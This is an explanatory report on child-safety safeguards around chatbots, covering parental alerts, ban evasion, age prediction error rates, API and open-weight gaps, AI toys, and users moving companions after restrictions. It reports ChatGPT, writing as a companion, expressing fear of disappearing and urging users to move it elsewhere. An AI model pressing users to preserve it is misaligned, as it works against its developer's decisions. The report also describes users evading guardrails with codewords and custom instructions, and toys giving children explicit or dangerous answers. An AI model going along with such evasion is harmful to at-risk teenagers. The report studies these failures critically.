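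Testers also opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as young teenagers might. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and sometimes said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen mode. A parent who saw such a reply could easily assume that the teen protections were on.

### Missed alerts and evasion need different remedies

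The columnist's second account was circumvention, but his 24-hour wait for an alert was a fault in the safeguard. The lack of alerts on Common Sense Media's linked accounts also points to a fault. The accounts with a false adult age involve both problems, because the user gives the wrong age and the software then fails to correct it.

The difference matters when a company decides what to improve. Suppose 1,000 teenagers write to ChatGPT about suicide, and 300 of them have linked their account to a parent's. Of these 300, 60 write from another account or without logging in. The company sends an alert for half of the remaining 240, so 120 parents find out.

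| Change to the safeguard | Parents who receive an alert |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| No linked teenager writes from elsewhere | 150 |
| The company sends an alert for every disclosure on a linked account | 240 |
| Every teenager links a parent, with the other rates unchanged | 400 |

With these invented numbers, stopping evasion adds only 30 alerts, while perfect detection adds 120. Getting every teenager to link a parent adds 280, but that figure is probably too high, since teenagers who link only because they must would have more reason to write from elsewhere.

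Better detection could also increase evasion. Once a parent confronts a teenager about an alert, the teenager knows that messages from that account can reach the parent, and may use another account or say nothing next time. The first alert could still be worthwhile if it led to help, but a company should not assume that later alerts will work as well.

Teenagers may also lack a linked parent for reasons other than evasion. A parent may never have heard of the controls or may not use ChatGPT, and a teenager may decline the invitation because home is unsafe. Common Sense Media suggests that OpenAI could require a link for all teenagers, but those without a supportive parent would then lose access or have a reason to lie about their age. The organisation's other proposal, a different source of help for teenagers without a linked parent, would avoid that problem.

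### Bans and second accounts

A ban is the strongest action a company can take against an account, but it may not stop the person from using the service. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Later in February 2026, the company told Canada's government that she had got around the ban with a second account.

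According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after police had named her, and then gave it to the police. She had evaded the company's existing systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts.

The second account confirms that OpenAI's ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, but it is less clear whether that account made any difference to the attack. As of late February, OpenAI had not shared her conversations with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether she gave new warning signs on the second account, or whether a second ban would have changed anything.

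OpenAI could also have contacted the police in June 2025. Its software had detected the first account and human reviewers had examined it, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. The police can look for a person regardless of how many accounts that person has, while a ban affects only an account. It is impossible to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

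After the attack, OpenAI said that under its new rules it would refer the same account to the police. The rules are more flexible about referring users who do not mention a target, method or time, and mental health and behavioural experts help review difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, objected that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported.

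OpenAI says it may close a banned user's other accounts, which requires working out which accounts belong to the same person. A company that requires strong evidence will miss some people who return, but one that accepts weak evidence may ban someone who merely shares a computer with a banned user. OpenAI allows appeals, which give wrongly banned users a way to correct the mistake.

Police referrals also have drawbacks. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty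 and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A referral may protect a child in such a case, but it can also lead to someone being detained on the basis of an incomplete record.

OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans. The number of banned users who return would be harder to establish, because the company can count only those it recognises.

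Banning a teenager for violent conversations at least prompts a notice to any linked parent, who can act outside ChatGPT by talking to the teenager and watching for a new account. Adults have no equivalent. ChatGPT may notify an adult's Trusted Contact about a serious suicide concern, but not about a ban for planning violence.

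## Can chatbots tell when a young user lies about age?

OpenAI's teen mode and Anthropic's adults-only rule both depend on the company knowing how old a user is. *Age assurance* covers any method of finding out, from a typed birthdate to a passport check. OpenAI and Character.AI rely largely on *age prediction*, in which software estimates a user's age from behaviour and account signals. If the software gets their age wrong, users can take a face scan or show an identity document.

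### Four ways to check an age

| Method | What it observes | How it fails | Cost in privacy and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birthdate | The date the user types | Accepts a false date | Very little |
| Age prediction | Behaviour and account signals | Misses minors who use the product as adults do, and flags adults who use it as minors do | The company analyses everyone's behaviour, and adults it misjudges have to prove their age |
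| Facial age estimation | A live photo or video of a face | Makes errors near the age limit, or scans the wrong person | Users must submit to a scan that works less well for some groups |
| Identity document | An official birthdate, sometimes matched to a selfie | Accepts a borrowed or forged document | Reveals the user's identity to the checker and excludes people without documents |

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of establishing users' ages on social media and on sites with age-restricted content. It covers verification through document checks, estimation from face scans, inference from behaviour, and parental consent. It also sets out five criteria from European Commission guidelines: a method should be accurate, work reliably outside the laboratory, resist evasion, intrude as little as possible and not discriminate. Under these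 guidelines, a method that minors can easily bypass counts as ineffective. British rules for pornography sites already treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient.

Face scans don't require a name or a passport, but they make the most mistakes near the legal limit, where accuracy matters most, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can look much the same. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations by the US standards institute NIST, which found that some error patterns also vary with skin tone. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that face scans are less accurate for marginalised users.

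Identity documents are more reliable evidence of age, but someone has to handle them. In its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, Discord promises that face videos stay on the user's device and that its vendors delete identity documents after reading the user's age from them. Discord also says that its current age-check vendors were not involved in a September 2025 security incident at a customer service contractor, and that it no longer works with that contractor.

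The European guidelines require companies to use the least intrusive of similarly effective methods. The review can therefore help a regulator decide what to ask about ChatGPT's age prediction, but the regulator would also need error rates for each method to apply the rule.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, adds the general topics a person discusses. The software can place a user in the teen mode even if they gave an adult birthdate. Its estimate can also change, so an adult may be moved into that mode after months of ordinary use.

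OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. But *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media's adult accounts never moved into the teen mode, even though testers wrote about starting puberty and middle-school homework. A new account offers little behaviour to analyse, so one might expect the default to apply. Perhaps the software treats a stated adult age as sufficient evidence.

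When the software moves an adult into teen mode, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birthdate or estimated age. Users who don't verify can keep using ChatGPT in teen mode.

In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would always have a quick way to confirm their age. Its help page still includes this promise for adults if an updated age prediction has moved them out of the adult mode. Other users have to check whether verification is available for their account, and a bug in the mobile app has shown the option to some users who cannot use it.

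OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it. This spares adults further analysis, but if a minor passes verification with an adult's help, age prediction can no longer catch the mistake.

OpenAI has not published an error rate for its age-classification system. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The same report puts the number of under-18 users at roughly 100 million a week, so that rate would mean 12 million minors misclassified. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12% from the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

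There is no corresponding public rate for adults whom the system mistakes for minors, though it does make that mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen mode who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. Their complaints cannot show how common the mistake is, because adults whom the system classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

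### What Character.AI has disclosed

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would introduce an age assurance system and end open-ended chats for under-18s. Until then, it had relied on the birthdate users entered. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false one.

Character.AI's new age-check system first appeared only in the United States. According to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025), the system estimates age from login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies, and sends some users to Persona for verification. PiunikaWeb also reports that signing in with a Google account is supposed to reduce how many adults the system wrongly flags, and that Persona keeps identity documents for a week. Character.AI has said less about what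 happens when the system is unsure, and it does not appear to have published an error rate.

During the transition, Character.AI also judged age by the type of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This could misclassify an adult who likes cartoon characters as a minor, or a 14-year-old who prefers darker characters as an adult.

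Many of Character.AI's minors probably claimed to be adults. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told the New York Times that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users said they were under 18, as quoted in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 members of the company's official Discord community and found that half of the most engaged users were 13 to 17. Members of a fan community are probably younger than the average user, so false ages may not explain the whole gap.

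### What an error rate means for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors. Its age prediction correctly flags 90% of the minors (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (its false-positive rate).

The system places 90,000 minors in teen mode and misses 10,000. It also restricts 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. A third of the 135,000 restricted accounts belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

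| Setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| More cautious: 97% sensitivity, 15% false positives | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Rates from a test on Reddit posts: 74% sensitivity, 1.6% false positives | 26,000 | 14,400 | 16% |

The last row uses measured rates, though not from a chatbot company. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used a language model to pick out Reddit posts that were probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. In an evaluation on 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of the teenage posts, and 95% of its teenage labels were correct. Their other figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.6%.

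In the example, the share of correct labels falls from 95% to 84% because teenagers hold only a tenth of the accounts but wrote nearly a third of the test posts. The researchers did not verify the writers' ages, and a company that sees months of activity has more evidence than one post provides. Even so, the test suggests that text alone can leave many teenagers undetected.

Appeals correct only one of the two errors, wrongly restricting adults. If two-thirds of the 45,000 restricted adults verify their age, 15,000 remain in the teen mode. The 10,000 missed minors have the adult version and little reason to appeal, so a company that judged its system by successful appeals would learn nothing about them.

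### Which minors does the system miss?

A teenager's chance of getting the teen mode depends heavily on whether they have told the truth about their age. Those who enter a real birthdate go straight into the teen mode, and age prediction is needed only for the rest. A sensitivity of 90% therefore doesn't mean that any given teenager has a nine in ten chance of getting the teen mode.

Of the 100,000 minors in the example, suppose 80,000 give their real age and 20,000 claim to be adults. If the software recognises only half of those who lie, the system still classifies 90,000 minors correctly, and the company could report a sensitivity of 90%. The 12% figure reported for OpenAI is ambiguous in the same way, because it could cover all minors or only those who gave an adult age.

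Teenagers at risk may be more likely to lie about their age. A 15-year-old who wants to discuss self-harm without a parent finding out has a reason to lie that someone doing algebra homework doesn't. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 minors are at risk and 40% of them give an adult age, twice the overall rate. If the software recognises half of these 2,000 as minors, it misses 1,000. An at-risk teenager is then twice as likely as the average minor to be missed, although the total number missed is still 10,000.

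The signals could also make some teenagers easier to recognise than others. Namvarpour and colleagues told their model to treat mentions of school, parents and exams as supporting evidence of youth, and slang as weak evidence. A teenager who writes mainly about feeling hopeless may offer few such clues. But someone in distress may also write for hours and mention school and parents constantly, which would make them easier to recognise than a teenager who asks one question a week.

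If a system mainly misses 17-year-olds who behave like 18-year-olds, its errors may do less harm than if it missed the same number of 13-year-olds. Outsiders could judge this only if the company published error rates by age, with separate rates for users who gave a false birthdate. The company could estimate these rates by inviting a random sample of users to verify their ages, though those who had lied would be the least likely to accept.

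### How Australian children responded to age checks

In December 2025, Australia began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Between that month and February 2026, Nansen and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 people aged 12 to 16. Thirteen of them were under the new age limit.

The participants described three kinds of evasion. They or their friends gave false information, such as an invented birthdate or an older relative's details. They opened new accounts, or had kept a spare in case they lost the first. Some also misled the software that estimates age from a face. They learned what worked from friends, school conversations and social media.

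Simple evasion was usually enough. Some participants were never checked, and others lost an account but got back in within days. Participants were also used to lying about their birthdates, because many platforms already had a minimum age of 13. "No one puts down their real date of birth," said one 16-year-old. Participants discussed tools that disguise a user's location but had not needed them.

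Australia's online safety regulator found something similar in a larger survey of parents, which Nansen and colleagues cite. About seven in ten children with accounts on several major platforms still had access after the ban.

The focus groups show how children think about age checks, but with only 15 participants, all middle-class and urban, they cannot show how common each kind of evasion is. Some children may also have exaggerated or kept quiet because they were talking in front of friends. The checks they faced also differ from ChatGPT's. A child who gets past a birthdate question on a social network may face no further test, but OpenAI's software can revise its age estimate as the child keeps writing. A false birthdate may therefore work less well on a chatbot over time.

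None of the participants reported moving to a different platform. One 12-year-old explained that TikTok had no alternate version. A social network is hard to replace because a user's friends are on it, but a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't depend on anyone else being there, so this finding is weak evidence of where chatbot users would go.

### Teenagers who refuse the check

Two of the Australian participants held back from an age check. One did not know whether her parents would allow a face scan. The other thought she would not look old enough, and that the rules probably existed for a reason. Their reasons suggest that parental authority or a child's own belief in the rules can make a check a deterrent, even when the technology is easy to deceive. The study does not report that either left a platform as a result.

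Nobody appears to have counted the teenagers who left a chatbot rather than verify their age. The pressure to leave should vary between products. On ChatGPT, a teenager who ignores the prompt loses some content and features but can keep talking. On Character.AI, someone the system classifies as a minor loses open-ended chats, which were the main reason to use the service. Lueks and colleagues note that low acceptance of an age check can also lead people to circumvent it, so some who refuse may return with another account.

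A company cannot easily tell from its own records how many teenagers leave when asked to verify their age. Suppose 20,000 of the 135,000 restricted accounts in the example become inactive after the request. Some may belong to teenagers who knew they would fail, and others to adults who did not want to hand over a passport. The company never learns their ages, so anywhere from none to all 20,000 could be teenagers. The system's accuracy figures would still count each teenager who leaves as a success, because the software classified the account correctly.

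## Which protections are missing from APIs, third-party apps and open-weight models?

A teenager who leaves ChatGPT to avoid an age check can still end up talking to one of OpenAI's models. Other companies sell apps and stuffed toys that send a user's words to those models through OpenAI's API. Someone with a little technical skill can also use the API directly, or download one of OpenAI's open-weight models and run it at home. In all of these cases the model still has its training, but most of the protections around ChatGPT are missing.

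### Four routes to OpenAI's models

In the table, "undocumented" means that OpenAI has described a protection for ChatGPT but not, in its guidance to developers, for the API.

| Protection | ChatGPT | API, used directly | Wrapper app | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the operator can add its own instructions | Yes, unless someone retrains it |
| Crisis classifier | Yes | Classifiers look for rule-breaking; crisis detection is undocumented | Operator's choice | Only if the person running the model adds one |
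| Safety routing | Yes | Undocumented | Operator's choice | None supplied |
| Crisis resources | Yes | Whatever the model writes | Whatever the model writes, plus anything the operator adds | Whatever the model writes |
| Age prediction | Yes | Undocumented | Operator's choice; OpenAI asks for age checks in some cases | None |
| Parental alerts | Yes, for linked accounts | Undocumented | Operator's choice | None |
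| Human review | Yes, before an alert | Undocumented for self-harm | Operator's choice; OpenAI asks for a way to escalate risky conversations if the app serves minors | None |
| Account ban | Yes | Yes | The operator can ban a user; OpenAI can suspend the operator | Impossible |

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which describes parental controls and age prediction as "product-level safeguards".

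OpenAI monitors the API. According to Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, it told the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, that it runs classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. But a 15-year-old who tells a tutoring app that they want to die is not breaking any rule, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would do anything beyond letting the model reply.

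### Who can see the conversation?

When a person uses ChatGPT, OpenAI holds the conversation, the account, the age estimate and any link to a parent. With a wrapper app, two companies each hold part of this information. The app's operator has the user's account, and perhaps a birthdate or a payment card, but may not monitor conversations at all. OpenAI receives the text, but its customer is the operator, and it cannot alert a parent if it doesn't know who the child is.

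An app's requests may also pass through another company's gateway before reaching the model. Vercel, which runs one such gateway, tells developers to identify each user by a code of at most 64 characters and to include no personal information.

OpenAI calls such a code a safety identifier. Its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells developers to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a string that does not reveal the original. OpenAI can then link messages from one person without learning who they are. However, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes identifiers as "recommended but not required".

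Suppose a tutoring app has 50,000 users, and OpenAI's classifiers flag 30 worrying messages in a month, 20 of them from one student. Without user identifiers, OpenAI could not tell that those 20 came from the same person, so it would miss a pattern that ChatGPT's safety summaries might catch. Even if each user had an identifier, a student who signed up again with another email address would get a new one.

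OpenAI designed the identifiers to deal with misuse. They let OpenAI block one person who sends high-risk requests, when it might otherwise have to block the developer's whole organisation. Developers can also have OpenAI's warning and deactivation notices sent to their own support staff. In principle, a developer could use such a notice to find a suicidal user's account and offer help, but it is unclear whether OpenAI sends notices about suicide risk. Cutting off a person in crisis without offering help could make things worse.

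A person who uses the API directly is both the developer and the user. OpenAI then has at least their email address and card number, and can close their account.

If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation. Some people may choose a local model for this reason, and some users have moved a companion to one after a restriction. If someone instead rents a server or uses an app that hosts the model, the host could monitor the text, but the model's developer still could not.

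The developer also cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. ChatGPT users received OpenAI's October 2025 retraining automatically, but a downloaded model keeps its old behaviour until the user replaces it. That behaviour may be poor to begin with, as Judd and colleagues found with OLMo-2-32b.

### Are replies safer in the app than through the API?

Losing the protections around ChatGPT would matter less if the model's replies were just as good elsewhere. In the most direct evidence on this, Transluce found that consumer apps were not generally safer than APIs, apart from their resource banners. This suggests that someone who moves from ChatGPT to the API loses the banner, the alerts and the human reviewers but gets replies of similar quality.

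The "Fake Friend" test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate cannot confirm this, because it has no comparable rate of harmful replies for the app.

People who leave ChatGPT are probably more likely to use a wrapper app than the API itself. The app's operator can give the model a character and set its own limits. A good test would send the same at-risk conversations to ChatGPT, to the API without added instructions, and to several wrapper apps that use the same model. It would repeat each conversation because replies vary. Comparing ChatGPT with the API would show what OpenAI's product adds, and comparing the API with each wrapper app would show what that operator adds or removes.

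Tests of AI toys give some idea of how much operators differ. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025) reported PIRG's tests of three toys. A fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence.

Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. It usually deflected questions about sex early in a conversation, but in longer ones it discussed explicit topics at length and introduced new ones. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot, refused most questions about dangerous objects. It may also use OpenAI's models, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information. If both toys were using OpenAI's models, much of the difference probably came from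 the limits that each toymaker had added.

### OpenAI's suspension of a toymaker

Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". It also confirmed that children under 13 may not use its models, although toymakers were already selling toys for younger children that ran on them.

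The report came out on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy then stopped selling all of its products and began a safety audit, as Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported.

A provider can suspend a developer and cut all of its products off from a model at once, which is impossible with a downloaded model. But OpenAI suspended the developer of the AI teddy bear only after outsiders had bought the bear, tested it and published the results. OpenAI said in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer using the API. This monitoring either missed the bear's conversations or did not lead to a suspension before the report appeared.

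OpenAI also controlled only part of what the bear did. Kumma's owners could choose a different model on a web page, and the bear was running one from the French company Mistral when it explained how to light a match. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) cites advice about matches as an example of what led to the suspension, but OpenAI could not have stopped Mistral's model from giving that advice.

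Gizmodo reported that FoloToy began selling its toys again after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". Futurism asked OpenAI and FoloToy whether FoloToy had regained its access, but neither company replied.

In 2026, PIRG found that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that the company's access remained revoked. Futurism suggests that FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. A new account would evade the ban in the same way as a banned ChatGPT user's second account, but it would restore access for all of FoloToy's customers. The ban would not prevent FoloToy from using an open-weight model, because such models can run without an OpenAI account.

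Opening a developer account appears to be easy. When PIRG tried to sign up with five providers, four of them (OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) asked only for basic details such as an email address and a card number. Anthropic also asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each time. Asking about minors would give the provider a list of declared children's products to check, though it would not stop a developer who lies. Google forbids developers from using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

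Kumma did better when PIRG tested it again in 2026, cutting off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension may have contributed, but so may the bad publicity, FoloToy's audit or a better model.

Another toy, the Smart AI Bunny, had not been fixed. Its Chinese maker, Alilo, said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG tested the toy, but a year later the bunny again gave testers sexually explicit answers. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that sellers have marketed it as using OpenAI's technology.

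KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's limits began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those of a GoLabs panda after 30 to 40. A short check before release would have missed both problems. Turning the panda off and on did not restore its limits, so a young child could be affected by an older sibling's earlier conversation.

PIRG shared these results with retailers, and Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the flagged toys. Retailers can therefore sometimes act where a model provider has not, but no retailer can remove a wrapper app that runs on its own website.

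The toy tests mainly covered content unsuitable for young children, so they cannot show how well a wrapper app would respond to someone with suicidal thoughts.

### Which safety tools must developers use?

OpenAI requires developers to protect minors but largely lets them choose how. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends its Moderation API, a free service that checks text for harmful content, and says developers may prefer to build their own filter. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use OpenAI's detection tools or whether any did.

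In its *Under 18 API Guidance*, OpenAI asks developers whose products serve minors to explain the AI to young users, filter content by age, monitor conversations and have a way to escalate high-risk ones. It also asks for age assurance "where required or otherwise appropriate". A developer could read this as permission to rely on a typed birthdate, or not to ask for an age at all.

The guidance makes the operator responsible for work that OpenAI does itself in ChatGPT. A large education company might be able to hire reviewers to read flagged conversations within an hour, but a single developer with a study app probably could not, and might be asleep when a student writes at 3 a.m.

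OpenAI also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that developers supply their own written policy, and the model decides whether a message breaks it. The developer's software has to act on that decision, for example by blocking a reply, showing a helpline or sending the case to a person.

In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made teen-safety policies for this classifier. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. None of the six explicitly covers suicide or self-harm, so a developer could adopt them all and still be unable to reliably detect a student who writes about wanting to die.

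OpenAI calls the policies "a starting point" and says they do not include all of its internal safeguards. It encourages developers to adapt the policies and add monitoring and other protections.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which helped develop the policies, said they set "a meaningful safety floor". His organisation receives funding from OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), but still rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Torney's description applies only to products whose developers choose to use the policies.

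Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer can add it to an app that runs on an open-weight model. This could help an app with many users, if its operator wants to protect them. It would do little for someone who runs a model alone at home, because they would have to install the monitor themselves and could switch it off.

Outsiders can rarely check which tools an operator uses. R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's toy tests, said in a statement published by Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, that the public has "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys or what guardrails they use. Often, a parent choosing between two toys or study apps cannot find out which model each one runs.

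### How many at-risk people use these routes?

Most people who seek emotional support from AI appear to use mainstream chatbots. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) cites research by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support, most commonly through general-purpose chatbots. It also cites an estimate that each week hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or another mental health emergency.

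Such an estimate is much harder to make for the other routes. OpenAI can count worrying conversations in ChatGPT by account, but on the API it can count the people involved only if operators send identifiers. Download counts for an open-weight model don't reliably show how many people use it, because one person may download several copies and many people may use a single copy through an app.

Surveys cannot easily fill the gap, because a student who reports using a study app may not know whose model is behind it. Even PIRG's researchers, who bought the toys Miko 3 and Curio's Grok and read the fine print, could not establish which models ran them.

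Counts of AI toys on sale can mislead, and they don't measure how many children talk to the toys. The Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) reported that searching Amazon for "AI toys" returned over 2,000 results. Child safety groups that examined the site later that year identified just over 50 such toys, Daily Voice reported. Search results can include duplicates and unrelated products.

Sales are a better measure. The toymaker Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by SoylentNews (2026). ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in late 2025, more than a thousand times as many. Some of Miko's toys may be unused, and most of the children who use them are presumably not in crisis.

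A small study confirms that some people use several of these routes for close relationships. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Participants used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and custom configurations of these systems. The researchers recruited them from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, so the interviews cannot show how common custom setups are. The researchers also did not select for people at risk, although some participants described emotional dependency and distress.

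OpenAI could provide a better figure by counting the user identifiers in API traffic that are linked to conversations with signs of suicide risk. This would miss apps that send no identifiers and count someone who used two apps twice, but it would give a first estimate for wrapper apps. For downloaded models, researchers would have to ask people, perhaps by adding a question about local models to surveys of people who use AI for emotional support.

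## Do users leave when a chatbot is restricted, and where do they go?

A user who meets a new restriction can accept it, get around it, move to another chatbot, or stop using chatbots. The *diversion share* is the fraction of affected users who move to another chatbot because of the restriction. If 1,000 teenagers lose a companion app and 300 of them start using another chatbot that they would not otherwise have used, the diversion share is 30%.

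The most direct evidence comes from several sudden changes that companies or governments made between 2023 and 2026 to what people could do with a chatbot. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who used chatbots for companionship.

### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, after action by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Users kept their accounts and companions, but the companions behaved differently. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which some users concluded that they were no longer talking to the same companion. That research dealt with mourning and the companion's identity, so it provides little evidence about how many people left Replika or what they used next.

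Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in 2023, so even users who would have accepted a change had to leave. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Jaime Banks, users variously understood the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Banks's study and other research also document attempts to preserve companions, and users' doubts about whether a recovered or rebuilt companion was still the same one.

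A complete shutdown should push more people to a competitor than a safeguard that leaves the product running. Even a precise count of where Soulmate's users went would therefore be a poor guide to what users do when ChatGPT adds a crisis banner.

### ChatGPT after GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, with little warning. Some people had built a companion on GPT-4o and missed its humour and spontaneity. That autumn, ChatGPT also began sending some sensitive messages to a different model for safety reasons. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in 2026.

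Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied how people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots dealt with such changes. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members. They also ran a survey and kept 43 of the 502 responses after removing spam and low-quality answers. They interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, who had been with their companions for almost ten months on average. None had set out to start a romance with a chatbot, and some had first used one for job applications or creative writing.

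Several participants stayed on ChatGPT and worked around its guardrails. Some used codewords for terms they expected to trigger a refusal. Others wrote custom instructions, which the chatbot applies to every conversation, to avoid triggering the guardrails. One interviewee who did this rejected jailbreaks because they seemed too much like hacking. People may therefore get around a safeguard without thinking of themselves as attacking it.

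Other participants left ChatGPT and took their saved records with them. Lee and colleagues report that six of the 13 interviewees moved a companion, two to Grok and one each to Claude, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat and a local model. Participants liked that Grok had relatively few guardrails but often disliked its manner, which they compared to a "frat-boy". They found Claude kind but less spontaneous than GPT-4o. Restrictions were evidently not the only thing that affected their choice.

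Moving a companion to another chatbot worked to varying degrees. One person found that the companion said the same things on Grok, if a little less poetically. Another accepted that the companion would be "a little bit different" on Gemini. Many participants reported that ChatGPT's messages, written as the companion, had encouraged the transfer and in some cases had expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. If these reports are accurate, a company's chatbot can encourage users to continue a relationship elsewhere even while the company is restricting it.

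Lee and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to end relationships with AI companions when they meet obstacles. However, they found their participants through communities and TikTok profiles devoted to AI companions, and collected their data between October and December 2025. Someone who gave up on a companion in August would probably have stopped visiting these communities by then. The study can therefore show that determined users find ways to continue, but it would have missed many of those who stopped. The researchers do not claim that their survey generalises.

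The forum data have the same limitation, because a change in a forum's mood doesn't show how many members left ChatGPT. About a third of the discussions concerned reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them. The forum's mood had been improving before the release of GPT-5 and gradually worsened afterwards. Some participants preferred the new model, though, and one found it clearer and no longer "mindlessly sycophantic".

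It is also unclear how many users moved because of safeguards. Participants complained about the loss of GPT-4o and about guardrails together, so a person who moved to Gemini might have done so for either reason. Losing a favourite model could drive users away even if the company did not remove it for safety reasons.

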